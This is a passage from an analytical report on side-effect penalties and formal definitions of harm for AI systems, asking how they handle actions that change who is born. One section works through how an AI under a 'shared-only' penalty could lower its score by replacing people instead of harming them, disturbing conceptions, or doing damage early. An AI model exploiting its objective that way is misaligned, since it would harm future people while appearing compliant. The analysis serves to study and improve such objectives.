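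The researchers trained the first agent with the expected-value version at 700 settings of α₂, from 0 to 7. At 0, it walked out with the key. Above 0, it returned the key on its way to the exit, which took little extra effort. At higher settings, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent and left the key near the entrance. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle setting. Beyond that, the first agent made large sacrifices to spare the second agent work that the second agent could have done itself with the same effort or less.

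In another experiment both agents acted at the same time. The second followed a fixed plan, and the first received a share α₂ of the second's reward at every step.

| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | makes its box, then returns the key |
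| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | lets the second agent use the key first |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. The first agent loses 8 by going second and spares the other agent a loss of 8, so going second is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1.

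Separate coefficients can also make the AI favour one agent at another's expense. In a test of the indexed version, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. If the AI's coefficient for the owner is 0, it takes the short path, and at 1 it goes around the garden. At 10, it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path.

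The experiments are good evidence that the coefficients work as intended in small grids. They don't test population changes, because the first agent can decide whether the second gets the key but not whether the second exists. Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how to obtain realistic value functions, which is hard for people one can observe and harder for a child who may never exist.

### Filling in the missing values

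The expected-value version leaves the number of agents open. Alamdari and colleagues point out that each V could belong to a different agent, be one of several guesses about the same agent, or combine the values of a whole group. A designer could therefore use three equally likely functions for the valley, one for Ann, one for Ben and one for whichever child is born next. Their average is 8 if the AI does nothing and 6 if it builds the dam. This fall of 2 is the totals rule's penalty of 6 divided by the number of people, three.

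The decreases-only version also gives a fall of 2. There is no child in the valley at the start, but a value function is a forecast, so it can give the next child a value of 8 in the starting state. If the dam also raised Ann from 8 to 10, the fall would shrink to 1⅓ in the expected-value version and stay at 2 in the decreases-only version. The totals rule and the pairing rule differ in the same way.

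So both versions can act as wide rules, but only because of what the designer chose V to stand for. With a separate function for Cal, the designer would need to know Cal's value in a world where Cal never exists. The indexed version always raises this problem if each index stands for a particular person, because it needs a value for every agent in every final state. There are at least four ways to fill the gap:

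- drop that agent's term
- use 0
- use some default level of welfare
- treat the index as a role, such as "the couple's child", that different people can fill

The next table shows the resulting penalties, with all coefficients and γ set to 1. "Sum" is the indexed version as published. "Decreases only" applies the comparison from the decreases-only version to each index, using the forecast from the starting state. The last two columns add Eli, a second newcomer with a welfare of 4. These penalties were calculated for this report and are not in the paper.

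| Missing value | Sum | Decreases only | Sum, with Eli | Decreases only, with Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drop the term | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| use 0 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| use a default of 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| treat the index as a role | 6 | 6 | needs another rule | needs another rule |

In a plain sum, dropping a term is the same as adding 0, and both give the totals rule. If the formula counts only decreases, dropping terms gives the shared-only rule, while using 0 gives the zero-for-absent rule.

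With a default of 5, Cal loses 3 by not existing and Dee loses 2 by existing. Adding Ben's loss brings the penalty to 6. Any default from 3 to 8 would give the same penalty. But a default of 5 also counts Eli's life as a loss of 1, even though it is worth living. The role-based method avoids this problem for Dee, who takes Cal's role, but it has no role for Eli.

A programmer could easily make this choice without noticing, because software often skips missing entries in a sum or treats them as 0. In the valley, the penalty could then be 1 or 9 depending on a technical setting.

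The choice matters even more in another formula from the paper, which rewards the AI according to how the worst-off agent fares. If absent agents have a value of 0, the lowest value is 0 whether or not the AI builds the dam, because either Cal or Dee is always absent. The AI's reward would then not depend on how the others fare, unless someone's life fell below 0. Hibbard rejects maximising the lowest rating partly for a similar reason, since the AI would have almost no way to raise the lowest rating if a dead person were rated 0.

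Alamdari and colleagues also have a version based on what agents can do rather than how well they fare. It uses "options", which are skills or tasks, and scores 1 for each option an agent could start in the final state and 0 for each it couldn't. In their test, five agents may later need a key to collect packages. The AI can leave it in a nearby room open to two of them, a second room open to four, or a distant common area open to all five. It chose the nearby room when α₂ was 1, the second room when it was 5, and the common area when it was 25. This version needs no extra rule for someone who doesn't exist, because they can't start any option and so score 0. A designer who wanted a different rule would have to override that score.

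### Groups and imagined experience

The group's 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, which means fitting an AI to many people's values at once, keeps these formulas but lets an index stand for a subgroup as well as an individual. This could help when the population changes, because "next year's students" can have a value function before anyone knows who they will be, and the same index still applies if different students arrive. The designer would still have to decide whether a group's value is a total or an average, which matters if the group's size can change.

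Alamdari and colleagues suggest two ways to make the result fairer, but both raise the problem of missing values again. The first gives larger caring coefficients to individuals or groups with lower expected rewards. If absent people had a value of 0, they would usually get the largest coefficients. The second combines the values within a group by voting, which requires deciding whether Cal or Dee gets a vote.

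Tong and colleagues, whose AI smashes a vat to free a trapped person, avoid the need to know other agents' values. Their AI learns many value functions from its own experience, each for a different set of random rewards. It can climb into a vat and get stuck, so it learns what being trapped does to its prospects. It then applies the same functions to the other agent's situation:

**empathy reward = average of [Q(other's state, action) − Q(other's state, no action)]**

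Q is the value of an action in a given state according to one of these functions, and the average covers all of them. Because gains count as well as losses, the AI makes an extra effort to rescue someone.

Both terms in the brackets start from the other agent's state at the time of the choice. Dee has no state when the AI decides whether to build the dam, so her term drops out and only the effects on Ann and Ben remain. The experiments include layouts with nobody in the vats, where the empathy reward has no one to apply to. In the simplest of these, an AI with the task and empathy rewards left 0.7% of the vats unbroken in late training. Adding the general side-effect penalty raised this to 99.2%.

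That penalty worked as a backstop for vats, but it would be a poor one for future children. It measures how much an action reduces the AI's own ability to do well under random reward functions, and that ability doesn't necessarily fall because Dee has a harder life than Cal.

### Objectives based on human power

Some recent work gives the AI the aim of keeping people powerful instead of a side-effect penalty. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines power roughly as the number of goals a person could achieve. The AI doesn't try to find out which of these goals the person has. In the paper's test, a locked door stands between a human and part of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although it got no reward for any particular goal.

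That test had only one human. To combine the power of several, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of axioms and derive the formula

**P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)**

The sum covers every human in a given set. I is a person's power in bits, so someone who can choose freely among eight goals has 3 bits. The parameter ξ is positive, and a higher value gives more protection to the least powerful. Under one of the axioms, adding an all-powerful human should leave P unchanged. They chose this axiom because they worry mainly about people losing power and wanted the most powerful to have little influence on the result.

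This axiom would have an odd consequence if the set of humans always contained just the people who exist. Each birth would count as a loss and each death as a gain, because anyone whose power is limited adds a positive amount to the sum and so lowers P. For example, if ξ = 1 and two people have 3 bits each, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 and P is 2. If a third person with 3 bits is born, P falls to about 1.4, although nobody has lost any power. With nobody left, the sum would be 0 and P would be infinite.

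In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the set of people is the same in every state, so people who die stay in it. The calculation above, which lets the set change, is not theirs. With their fixed set, if one of the two people above dies and so drops to 0 bits, P falls from 2 to about −0.2, as it should. Adapting the formula by dropping the terms of people who don't exist is risky, because a dropped term counts as unlimited power rather than as 0, as it would in a sum of welfare.

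A designer could follow Hibbard and fix the set at the people alive when the AI chooses. Cal and Dee would then matter only through the goals of people like Ann and Ben, who may want to be able to raise a healthy child. A single birth raises a question of population ethics even in a context as small as the valley, though both papers say that such questions, and questions about who counts as human, may arise in "very large contexts".

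No AI objective from 2025 or 2026 based on the combined power or welfare of humans appears to include a rule for a changing population. The nearest thing is an ethical theory, *Eigenism* (2026), which weights newcomers by how much distinctive information connects them to the existing community. It considers a case where M people with barely happy lives join a community of N flourishing people to whom they have little connection. The newcomers' combined contribution is proportional to M/(N + M), so it has an upper limit. In a community of three, three newcomers would contribute half of that limit, and 27 would contribute nine-tenths.

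## From 2022: formal definitions of harm and people who exist in only one world

The per-agent penalties of Alamdari and colleagues require a value for every agent in every world. In 2022, two groups of researchers defined harm mathematically so that an AI could calculate how much harm an action would do. Both definitions compare how a person fares with how that person would or could have fared otherwise. Neither includes a rule for someone who exists in only one of the worlds.

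### Harm compared with a default action

Most philosophers who try to define harm start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) counts Parfit's non-identity problem among five serious objections to this account.

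Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a formula. They compare the action with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment:

**harm = E[max(0, U(default action) − U(action taken))]**

U is the affected person's utility, and E is the average over everything the AI is uncertain about. The two actions are compared case by case, with the patient's hidden traits the same under both. Swapping the two utilities gives the expected benefit.

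The main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, because half of the 40% whom treatment 1 doesn't help recover anyway.

With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the formula gives treatment 1 a harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would also have died without it. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients and half of those would have survived the disease.

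| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In both rows, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the rise in the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds: expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility. An AI that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. To make it avoid harm, they replace utility with the **harm-penalised utility**

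**V = U − λh**

where h is the harm and λ is the AI's aversion to causing it. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. If λ is above 3, treatment 2 scores lower than no treatment at all.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has money in the stock market, and her AI assistant can scale the investment, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, and instead shrinks or cancels the investment because it is penalized for ordinary market swings. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, and makes the trade if λ is high enough.

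Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to medical data, using a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and taking a dose of zero as the default. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most, a lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the improvement.

### When one of the two utilities is missing

In the valley, the formula gives Ann a harm of 0 and Ben a harm of 1. It is undefined for Dee, who has no U(default action), and for Cal, who has no U(action taken).

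The harm formula lacks a figure whenever a choice changes who exists, even if nobody finds the choice objectionable. Bontly, in *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect*, calls such a change a non-identity effect. Choosing to have one child rather than none has this effect.

As with the indexed penalties, a programmer could use 0 for a missing figure or skip the person. The medical example makes 0 tempting, since a patient who dies has a utility of 0, but that patient existed and lost the rest of a life. The next table shows both choices for the whole valley. (Richens and colleagues do not consider births, so these figures are new here.)

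| Missing figures | Benefit | Harm | Benefit − harm | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use 0 | 3 | 9 | −6 | −6 |
| skip the person | 0 | 1 | −1 | −6 |

If we assign zero welfare to people in the world where they don't exist, the theorem still holds and the harm is 9, as under the zero-for-absent rule. If we skip people who exist in only one world, the harm is 1, as under the shared-only rule, but benefit minus harm no longer equals the change in total welfare, because replacing Cal with Dee lowers the total by 5 and counts as neither harm nor benefit. This is a mathematical reason to prefer zeros, but it doesn't answer the objection that Cal suffers no loss.

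The harm-penalised utility can still reflect the swap, because it includes U as well as h. Suppose a designer takes U to be everyone's total welfare and counts harm only to shared agents. Building the dam then scores 18 − λ and doing nothing scores 24. Each unit that Ben loses lowers the score by 1 + λ, while each unit of difference between Cal and Dee lowers it by 1. This is a two-tier view of the kind Parfit discussed. A designer who used zeros would add 8λ to the penalty for Cal, giving Cal's non-existence the same extra weight as an injury to a living person.

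### Harm with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the standard medicine is the default action, the doctor did not depart from it, so under the formula there is no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the action the doctor ought to take, so one can instead compare the medicine with no treatment, in which case it harmed the patient.

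Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harmful. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms them if it also meets a third:

- **H1:** the person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default.
- **H2:** the action, rather than some alternative action, causes the actual outcome rather than another outcome that is better for the person.
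- **H3:** the outcome that the alternative action would really have produced is no worse for the person than the actual one.

The default depends on what people can reasonably expect. Robin would be better off if Batman gave him a set of golf clubs, but he has no claim to them. The default is therefore Robin's utility without the clubs, and H1 fails if Batman decides not to give them. A waiter in the United States, where customers normally tip, can have a higher default that includes the tip, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter.

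An action can satisfy H2 but not H3. When we test whether an action caused an outcome, the definition lets us keep some other facts as they actually were while we change the action. In the paper's example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. Its passenger, Bob, is injured and has a utility of 0.5. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and Bob's utility would have been 0. But we may hold fixed the fact that it did not hit the stationary car, and imagine that it had not hit the fence either. Bob is then unhurt, with a utility of 1, so H2 holds. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have left him worse off. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

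Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that alternative and he is right about his driving, H3 holds too. Like Meacham's theory, the definition can therefore give a different answer when the agent has another option.

### Does the dam harm Dee?

The paper scales utilities from 0 to 1, but the valley's figures don't need rescaling because H1 to H3 depend only on their order. This application to Dee and the figures below are not from the paper.

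Dee's welfare is 3, so any default above 3 satisfies H1. But H2 requires another outcome that is better for her, and without the dam she never exists. If never existing has no defined utility, it cannot be better for her than a life at 3, and if its utility is 0, it is worse. H2 holds only if the designer rates never existing above 3, which would be strange given that her life is worth living.

Beckers and colleagues have a good reason not to judge harm by the default alone. For some diseases with no permanent cure, surgery can at best give temporary relief. After successful surgery, the patient is still below the default of being alive and healthy, but nobody would say that the surgery harmed the patient. Dee may be in the same position if a life at 3 is the best she could have had.

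But the rule about keeping facts fixed gives H2 another way to hold. Suppose the dam affects Dee in two ways. It changes when her parents conceive, which is why she exists, and it ruins the soil, which is why her life is hard. If we hold her conception fixed and take away the dam, she could grow up on good soil, perhaps with a welfare of 8, so H2 holds and the dam harms her. If her life is hard because of an inherited illness instead, taking away the dam makes no difference to her and H2 fails. The definition would therefore treat the two cases differently, even though the dam leads to the same two children with the same welfare in both.

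The result also depends on how the designer builds the model. Beckers and colleagues let us hold causes of an outcome fixed, but not the separate parts of the outcome. So we may hold "Dee is conceived" fixed if it is modeled as a cause, but not if it is modeled as part of the outcome. The definition doesn't specify which to choose, and for a newcomer that choice can determine the verdict.

### Mike's sailboat

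H2 closely follows a definition of harm that Thomas Bontly proposed in 2016 to solve the non-identity problem. In Bontly's version, an action harms a person if doing it, rather than some alternative, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the first than in the second. He defines benefits in the same way.

*Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem* (Carlson and Johansson, 2019) explains how Bontly applies this to Parfit's energy case. A community chooses a risky policy that causes a catastrophe two hundred years later, and Mike dies in it. He had a rewarding job, a happy marriage and a sailboat, and would never have existed if the community had chosen the safe policy.

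Bontly argues that the risky policy doesn't benefit Mike by giving him a sailboat, because the alternative was never existing, not a duller life on land. But the policy does cause the catastrophe, and Mike would have been better off if the catastrophe had not happened. So the policy harms him without benefiting him, which would explain why it was wrong.

Carlson and Johansson reply that Bontly treats the catastrophe and the sailboat differently for no good reason. If the catastrophe is contrasted with a longer life for Mike, the risky policy does not cause the one rather than the other, since Mike would not exist under the safe policy. If the catastrophe is contrasted only with its not happening, the policy does harm him. But by the same kind of contrast, the policy also causes him to own a sailboat, since he would own none if he never existed. Without the sailboat, his life would have been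 less happy. The same is true of his job and marriage. Mike's life is good on the whole, so the benefits outweigh the harm and the policy benefits him overall.

I cannot see a way around this within Bontly's account, and the formal version only partly avoids it. Suppose the model includes Mike's conception as a cause, so that we may hold it fixed. If we keep his conception and the good things in his life but switch to the safe policy, he survives and H2 holds, so the actual policy harms him. But if benefit is defined the same way, we may instead keep his conception and the catastrophe, and let the safe policy remove the chance meeting that led him to take up sailing. That leaves him worse off, so the actual policy also benefits him.

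Beckers and colleagues do not think that benefit is always the mirror image of harm, so they could refuse this last step. H3 is a further obstacle, though. The safe policy would really have led to a world without Mike, and H3 asks whether that is worse for him than his actual life. If his non-existence has a utility of 0, it is worse, and the policy does not strictly harm him. The community could then defend itself just as the car's manufacturer did, by saying that the alternative was worse for the victim. If his non-existence has no utility, H3 has no answer. Bontly's solution survives in the formal version only as a finding of harm that depends on the model, and that finding does not show that the policy was wrong. (This extension to the formal definition is also new here.)

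### The size of a harm and the number of people

H1 to H3 determine whether there is harm but not how much. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, measures the harm by how far the person's utility falls below either the default or the better outcome in H2, whichever is lower. If there were several alternatives, the paper uses the one that gives the largest harm.

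The next table applies this to the valley with defaults of 5 and 8, assuming that Dee would have a welfare of 8 on good soil. It leaves out Cal, who has no utility if the AI builds the dam.

| Default | Ben | Dee, conception free to change | Dee, conception held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

With a default of 8 and Dee's conception held fixed, the total is 6, as under the pairing rule. With a default of 5, Ben's loss doesn't count, because at 7 he is still above the default. The AI could take two more units from him and the measured harm would stay at 0. A side-effect penalty with one default for everybody would therefore not protect well-off people from losses that leave them at or above that default.

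Comparing a treatment with every alternative also changes the result in the medical example. *Quantifying Harm* gives treatment 1 a harm of 0.16, because 20% of patients die after it and four-fifths of those would have survived with treatment 2. It gives treatment 2 a harm of 0.2. Richens and colleagues object that nobody is worse off with treatment 1 than with no treatment, and that doctors normally judge a drug's risks against a placebo, not against the best choice for each patient. This objection is especially strong for side-effect penalties, because a penalty for every failure to do the best thing would also penalize an AI for doing nothing, and so would push it to interfere.

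The simplest way to combine harms to many people is to multiply each harm by its probability and add the results. Beckers and colleagues think this is not always appropriate. *Quantifying Harm* considers giving some probabilities more weight than others, and adding a penalty when harm falls disproportionately on one group. "Children born after the dam" could be such a group, whoever they turn out to be. But the penalty is calculated from the harm to each member, so we have to determine how much Dee is harmed before we can tell whether her group bears a disproportionate share.

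The companion paper also discusses a difficulty raised by Alastair Norcross. One death may seem less bad than a great many injuries, each slightly less bad than death. We can repeat the comparison with more people and milder injuries until we reach a vast number of headaches. Yet many people think that no number of headaches is worse than a death, so together these judgements form a cycle.

### Three treatments in a circle

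Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a circle with only three options. Their hypothetical patients have latent tuberculosis, which causes no illness yet but may later. The table gives the chance of each result, with its place on a scale from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
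| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Sawant and Stensrud define a treatment's counterfactual harm as the probability that it leaves a patient worse off than the current treatment would have. No trial can observe the same patient under two treatments, so they can only calculate a range for this probability. Strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients compared with no treatment, and help the rest. Weak antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a patient is at least as likely to gain as to lose would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics harm between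 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment.

The circle arises because the measure counts how many patients lose and ignores how much they lose, so saving someone from death counts the same as sparing someone some nausea. Richens and colleagues weight each loss by its size, so their formula does not produce this circle. With utilities from 1 to 6, expected benefit and expected harm are equal in every pair, because all three averages are 3.5. If λ is above 0, whichever treatment is the default scores highest. More generally, an AI that maximises harm-penalised utility will switch from a default only if expected utility rises by at least λ times the harm, and a series of such rises cannot lead back to where it began. This argument relies on the theorem about benefit and harm, so it covers changing populations only if every missing person is assigned a utility.

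A single fixed baseline also removes the circle, even if we count only how many patients lose, because each treatment then has one probability of harm and we can rank the treatments by it. The ranges below follow from those of Sawant and Stensrud, who don't present them this way.

| Baseline | Harm of no treatment | Harm of strong antibiotics | Harm of weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 to 5/6 |
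| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 |

Each row gives a consistent ranking, but the rankings differ between rows. Strong antibiotics rank above weak ones if the baseline is no treatment, but below no treatment if the baseline is weak antibiotics. The baseline always ranks first. This is a reason to prefer the inaction baseline over the stepwise one for a side-effect penalty. An AI whose baseline resets after each action could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, although it would have refused to go directly from no treatment to weak antibiotics. The shared-only rule has the same weakness when an AI moves through Arrhenius's three populations one at a time.

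### Comparing averages

Sawant and Stensrud recommend a different measure, **interventionist harm**, under which a treatment is harmful if average utility is lower with it than with the current treatment. Each treatment has its own average, so the comparisons cannot form a circle. Researchers can estimate the averages from an ordinary trial, without guessing what one patient would have experienced under two treatments.

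The ranking then depends largely on the scale. If the six results score 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics average 6, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2. If they score 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud say that each possible order of the three options follows from some scale of this kind.

Comparing averages has an advantage for births that the medical examples don't show. Suppose the valley's next child has an equal chance of a welfare of 3 or 8 whatever the AI does, but even a trivial action causes a different child to be born, whose welfare is drawn independently with the same odds. If "the next child" is treated as a role, there is a welfare level to compare in both worlds. There is a 1/4 chance that the next child would have had 8 without the action and has 3 with it, so the formula from Richens and colleagues gives an expected harm of 1.25. The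 trivial action would incur this penalty although it makes no child's prospects worse. Interventionist harm is 0, because the average is 5.5 either way. If the dam lowers the next child's welfare from 8 to 3, both measures give a loss of 5.

For people who already exist, comparing averages misses harms that the first formula was designed to detect. One patient in ten dies from Treatment 2 but would have lived without it. The treatment still causes no interventionist harm, because it raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. A designer could use the first formula for Ann and Ben, who can lose something, and compare averages for children born later. The penalty for the dam would then be 1 for Ben and 5 for the next child, and lifting a finger would carry no penalty.

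## What a penalty limited to shared agents rewards

The shared-only rule penalizes an AI only for losses to people who exist in both the action world and the baseline. The AI can lower its penalty by doing less harm to those people, as the designer intends, or by making the harm fall on people who exist in only one of the worlds. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how an AI would behave under this rule, so the penalties below are new calculations.

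### Replacing someone can cost less than harming them

Suppose the AI could instead manage the valley's water by digging a canal. The canal would take as much of Ben's land as the dam would and make Cal's life somewhat harder, but it wouldn't change which child the couple have.

| Agent | Baseline | Canal | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cal | 8 | 6 | does not exist |
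| Dee | does not exist | does not exist | 3 |

Most people would call the canal the less harmful project. Ben loses the same either way, and the valley's next child has a welfare of 6 with the canal but only 3 with the dam. The shared-only rule ranks the dam as less harmful because it counts Cal's loss of 2 but not Dee's hard life.

| Rule | Penalty for Canal | Penalty for Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-only | 3 | 1 |
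| Totals | 3 | 6 |
| Pairing | 3 | 6 |
| Zero-for-absent | 3 | 9 |

If each project earns a task reward of 5 and β is 1, the AI scores 2 for the canal and 4 for the dam under the shared-only rule, so it builds the dam. It digs the canal under any of the other rules.

Raising β makes the problem worse. The gap between the two penalties is 2β, so the AI prefers the dam unless the canal earns at least 2β more. If β is 4, the canal has to earn more than 13 to beat the dam's 5. The penalty for Ben's loss rules out the dam as well only when β exceeds 5.

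The AI could also change who is born without building a dam. It could dig the canal and cut off the couple's water for an evening, so that they conceive at a different time and have a different child. That child would live at 6, just as Cal would have, but would be a newcomer, so the penalty would drop from 3 to 1. The disturbance helps nobody, and preventing the birth altogether would lower the penalty by the same amount. An AI that simply compares the scores of many plans would favour the ones that disturb conceptions, whether or not it represents replacement as a strategy.

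The AI could lower its expected penalty without knowing which child was on the way. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, gives principles that determine how a rule for outcomes that are certain extends to uncertain ones. Thomas's own theory replaces each group's size and welfare with their expected values. If we extend the shared-only rule similarly, each loss counts in proportion to the chance that the person exists in both worlds. Suppose the dam ruins the soil, so that the next child will live at 3 whoever it is, and there is a 50% chance that the dam changes who it is. The expected penalty is Ben's 1 plus half of the child's loss of 5, or 3.5. Each percentage point that the AI adds to the chance of replacement lowers the expected penalty by 0.05.

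### New lives that are bad

Now suppose the AI's action leaves Ann, Ben and Cal at 8 but leads to one more child, Flo, whose life is full of pain and has a welfare of −5. The shared-only penalty is 0, and would be 0 even for a million children like Flo. Each of the other three rules gives a penalty of 5. Total welfare falls from 24 to 19. The pairing rule matches Cal with Cal and counts the unpaired Flo because her welfare is below 0. The zero-for-absent rule treats her as dropping from 0 to −5.

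In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes Nikita, who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent a huge number of awful lives. If newcomers don't count at all, she acts wrongly, but few people believe she does. An AI in her position would incur a penalty for making existing people slightly worse off but none for letting the awful lives go ahead.

The obvious repair is to add to the penalty the amount by which each newcomer's welfare falls below 0, following the asymmetry between miserable and happy new lives. Flo then adds 5 to the penalty. But the penalty for the dam is still only 1, since Dee's life is worth living. Replacing someone also still carries a smaller penalty than harming them when the result is a bad life. Lowering Cal's welfare from 8 to −2 carries a penalty of 10, while replacing Cal with a different child at −2 carries a penalty of 2.

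Thomas tests this kind of repair with a choice called Mixed Addition. In one option Adam, who represents the current generation, lives alone with a welfare of 10. In the other, Eve and Cain also live good lives, and Abel has a welfare of −1. Only Abel has a complaint, so some theories say we ought to choose the option with only Adam. Any long future will contain some people like Abel, so these theories seem to favour extinction. Thomas thinks the happiness of Eve and Cain can justify creating all three people, even though it can't make creating them obligatory.

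A designer could copy this by letting good new lives cancel bad ones, but must then decide how far the cancelling goes. Thornley calls a person-affecting view "very hard", "hard" or "soft" depending on what good new lives can make up for. The table shows each version as a penalty. In the baseline, only Nicholas exists, with welfare 100. The newcomers are Vivianne, who has a very good life, and Mana, who has welfare −1.

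| Good new lives can offset | Add Vivianne and Mana | Add Vivianne, Nicholas drops to 99 | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (very hard) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the misery of other newcomers (hard) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| losses to shared agents as well (soft) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No version penalizes replacing Cal. In the soft version, Dee's 3 cancels the loss to Ben, so the AI could take Ben's land without penalty as long as someone new was born.

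The repair has a worse problem, because almost any action changes who is born later. Suppose 1,000 people will be born later in the baseline and ten of them will live at −1. The AI does something harmless that changes who is born, and again ten out of 1,000 live at −1. The outcome is no worse, but all ten are now newcomers, so the very hard version gives a penalty of 10. It would penalize nearly every action for all the misery in the future.

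The designer can avoid this by subtracting the misery of absent agents, so that the AI is penalized only if total misery rises. Another of Thomas's cases supports the change. Three people will have slightly bad lives unless three different people with good lives exist instead, which would leave Adam slightly worse off. Thomas expects many kinds of views to support the replacement, because the bad lives give grounds for complaint. But the designer must now compare one person's misery with another's, and avoiding such comparisons was a main reason for choosing the shared-only rule.

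*Repugnance and replacement* describes a two-step procedure, based on the work of the economist Partha Dasgupta, that does deal with Dee. The first step rules out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people. The second picks whichever remaining outcome is best for the people who exist in every outcome. Applied only to plans that supply the water, the procedure rules out the dam, because the canal also leaves three people in the valley and is better. An AI could avoid this result by causing one extra birth along with the dam. The two plans would then have different numbers of people, so the first step would no longer compare them, and they would tie at the second because Ann and Ben fare equally well in both.

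### When newcomers gain protection

Suppose the AI has built the dam, Dee has been born, and the AI is now considering a change that would lower her welfare from 3 to 1. Whether the penalty applies depends on the baseline. The table compares this change with two earlier choices.

| Baseline | Lower Cal from 8 to 6 before birth | Replace Cal with Dee | Later lower Dee from 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
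| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction from the start | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The inaction baseline never contains Dee, so she remains a newcomer for her whole life. The AI could reduce her to −20 without incurring a penalty, and could do the same to her children. The longer the AI runs, the fewer living people appear in the baseline, until the AI can harm everyone around it without penalty.

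A stepwise baseline handles this much better. It already includes Dee by then, so lowering her welfare incurs a penalty of 2. But the penalty never covers the hard life that the dam gave her. The forecasts that Krakovna and colleagues use for delayed effects can account for a vase that breaks later, because the vase is in both projected worlds. When the AI builds the dam, Dee is in only one of them, so there is nothing to subtract. From the next action on, further harm to her is measured against her welfare of 3.

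The AI therefore lowers its penalty by doing its damage early and in large steps. The penalty counts a child's whole loss if the AI pollutes the soil after the child is conceived, but counts none of the loss if the same action both pollutes the soil and changes who is conceived.

With a starting-state baseline, Canal and Dam each get a penalty of 1, since neither Cal nor Dee exists when the AI begins. This removes the incentive to replace Cal, but only because the penalty then protects no future children.

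The rule can also miss harms that count even under a narrow principle. Suppose the AI could fit the dam with a filter that raises Dee's welfare from 3 to 7 but lowers task reward by 0.1. Dee will exist with or without the filter, so leaving it out makes a particular person worse off. But the penalty is 1 either way, because it compares each plan with a baseline that doesn't contain her. The AI therefore leaves the filter out to keep the extra 0.1. A stepwise baseline doesn't help if the AI could add the filter later, because not adding it is the same as the inaction used for comparison. To count this loss, the designer would have to compare the AI's plans with one another as well as with the baseline.

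### Protection that fades

The faster disturbances spread, the faster the list of shared agents empties. As a simple, rough model, suppose a population stays the same size, everyone lives for 80 years, and births occur at a constant rate. Suppose also that after the AI acts, the chance that a newborn is the same child in both worlds halves every ten years.

| Years after the action | Share of living people who exist in both worlds |
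|---|---|
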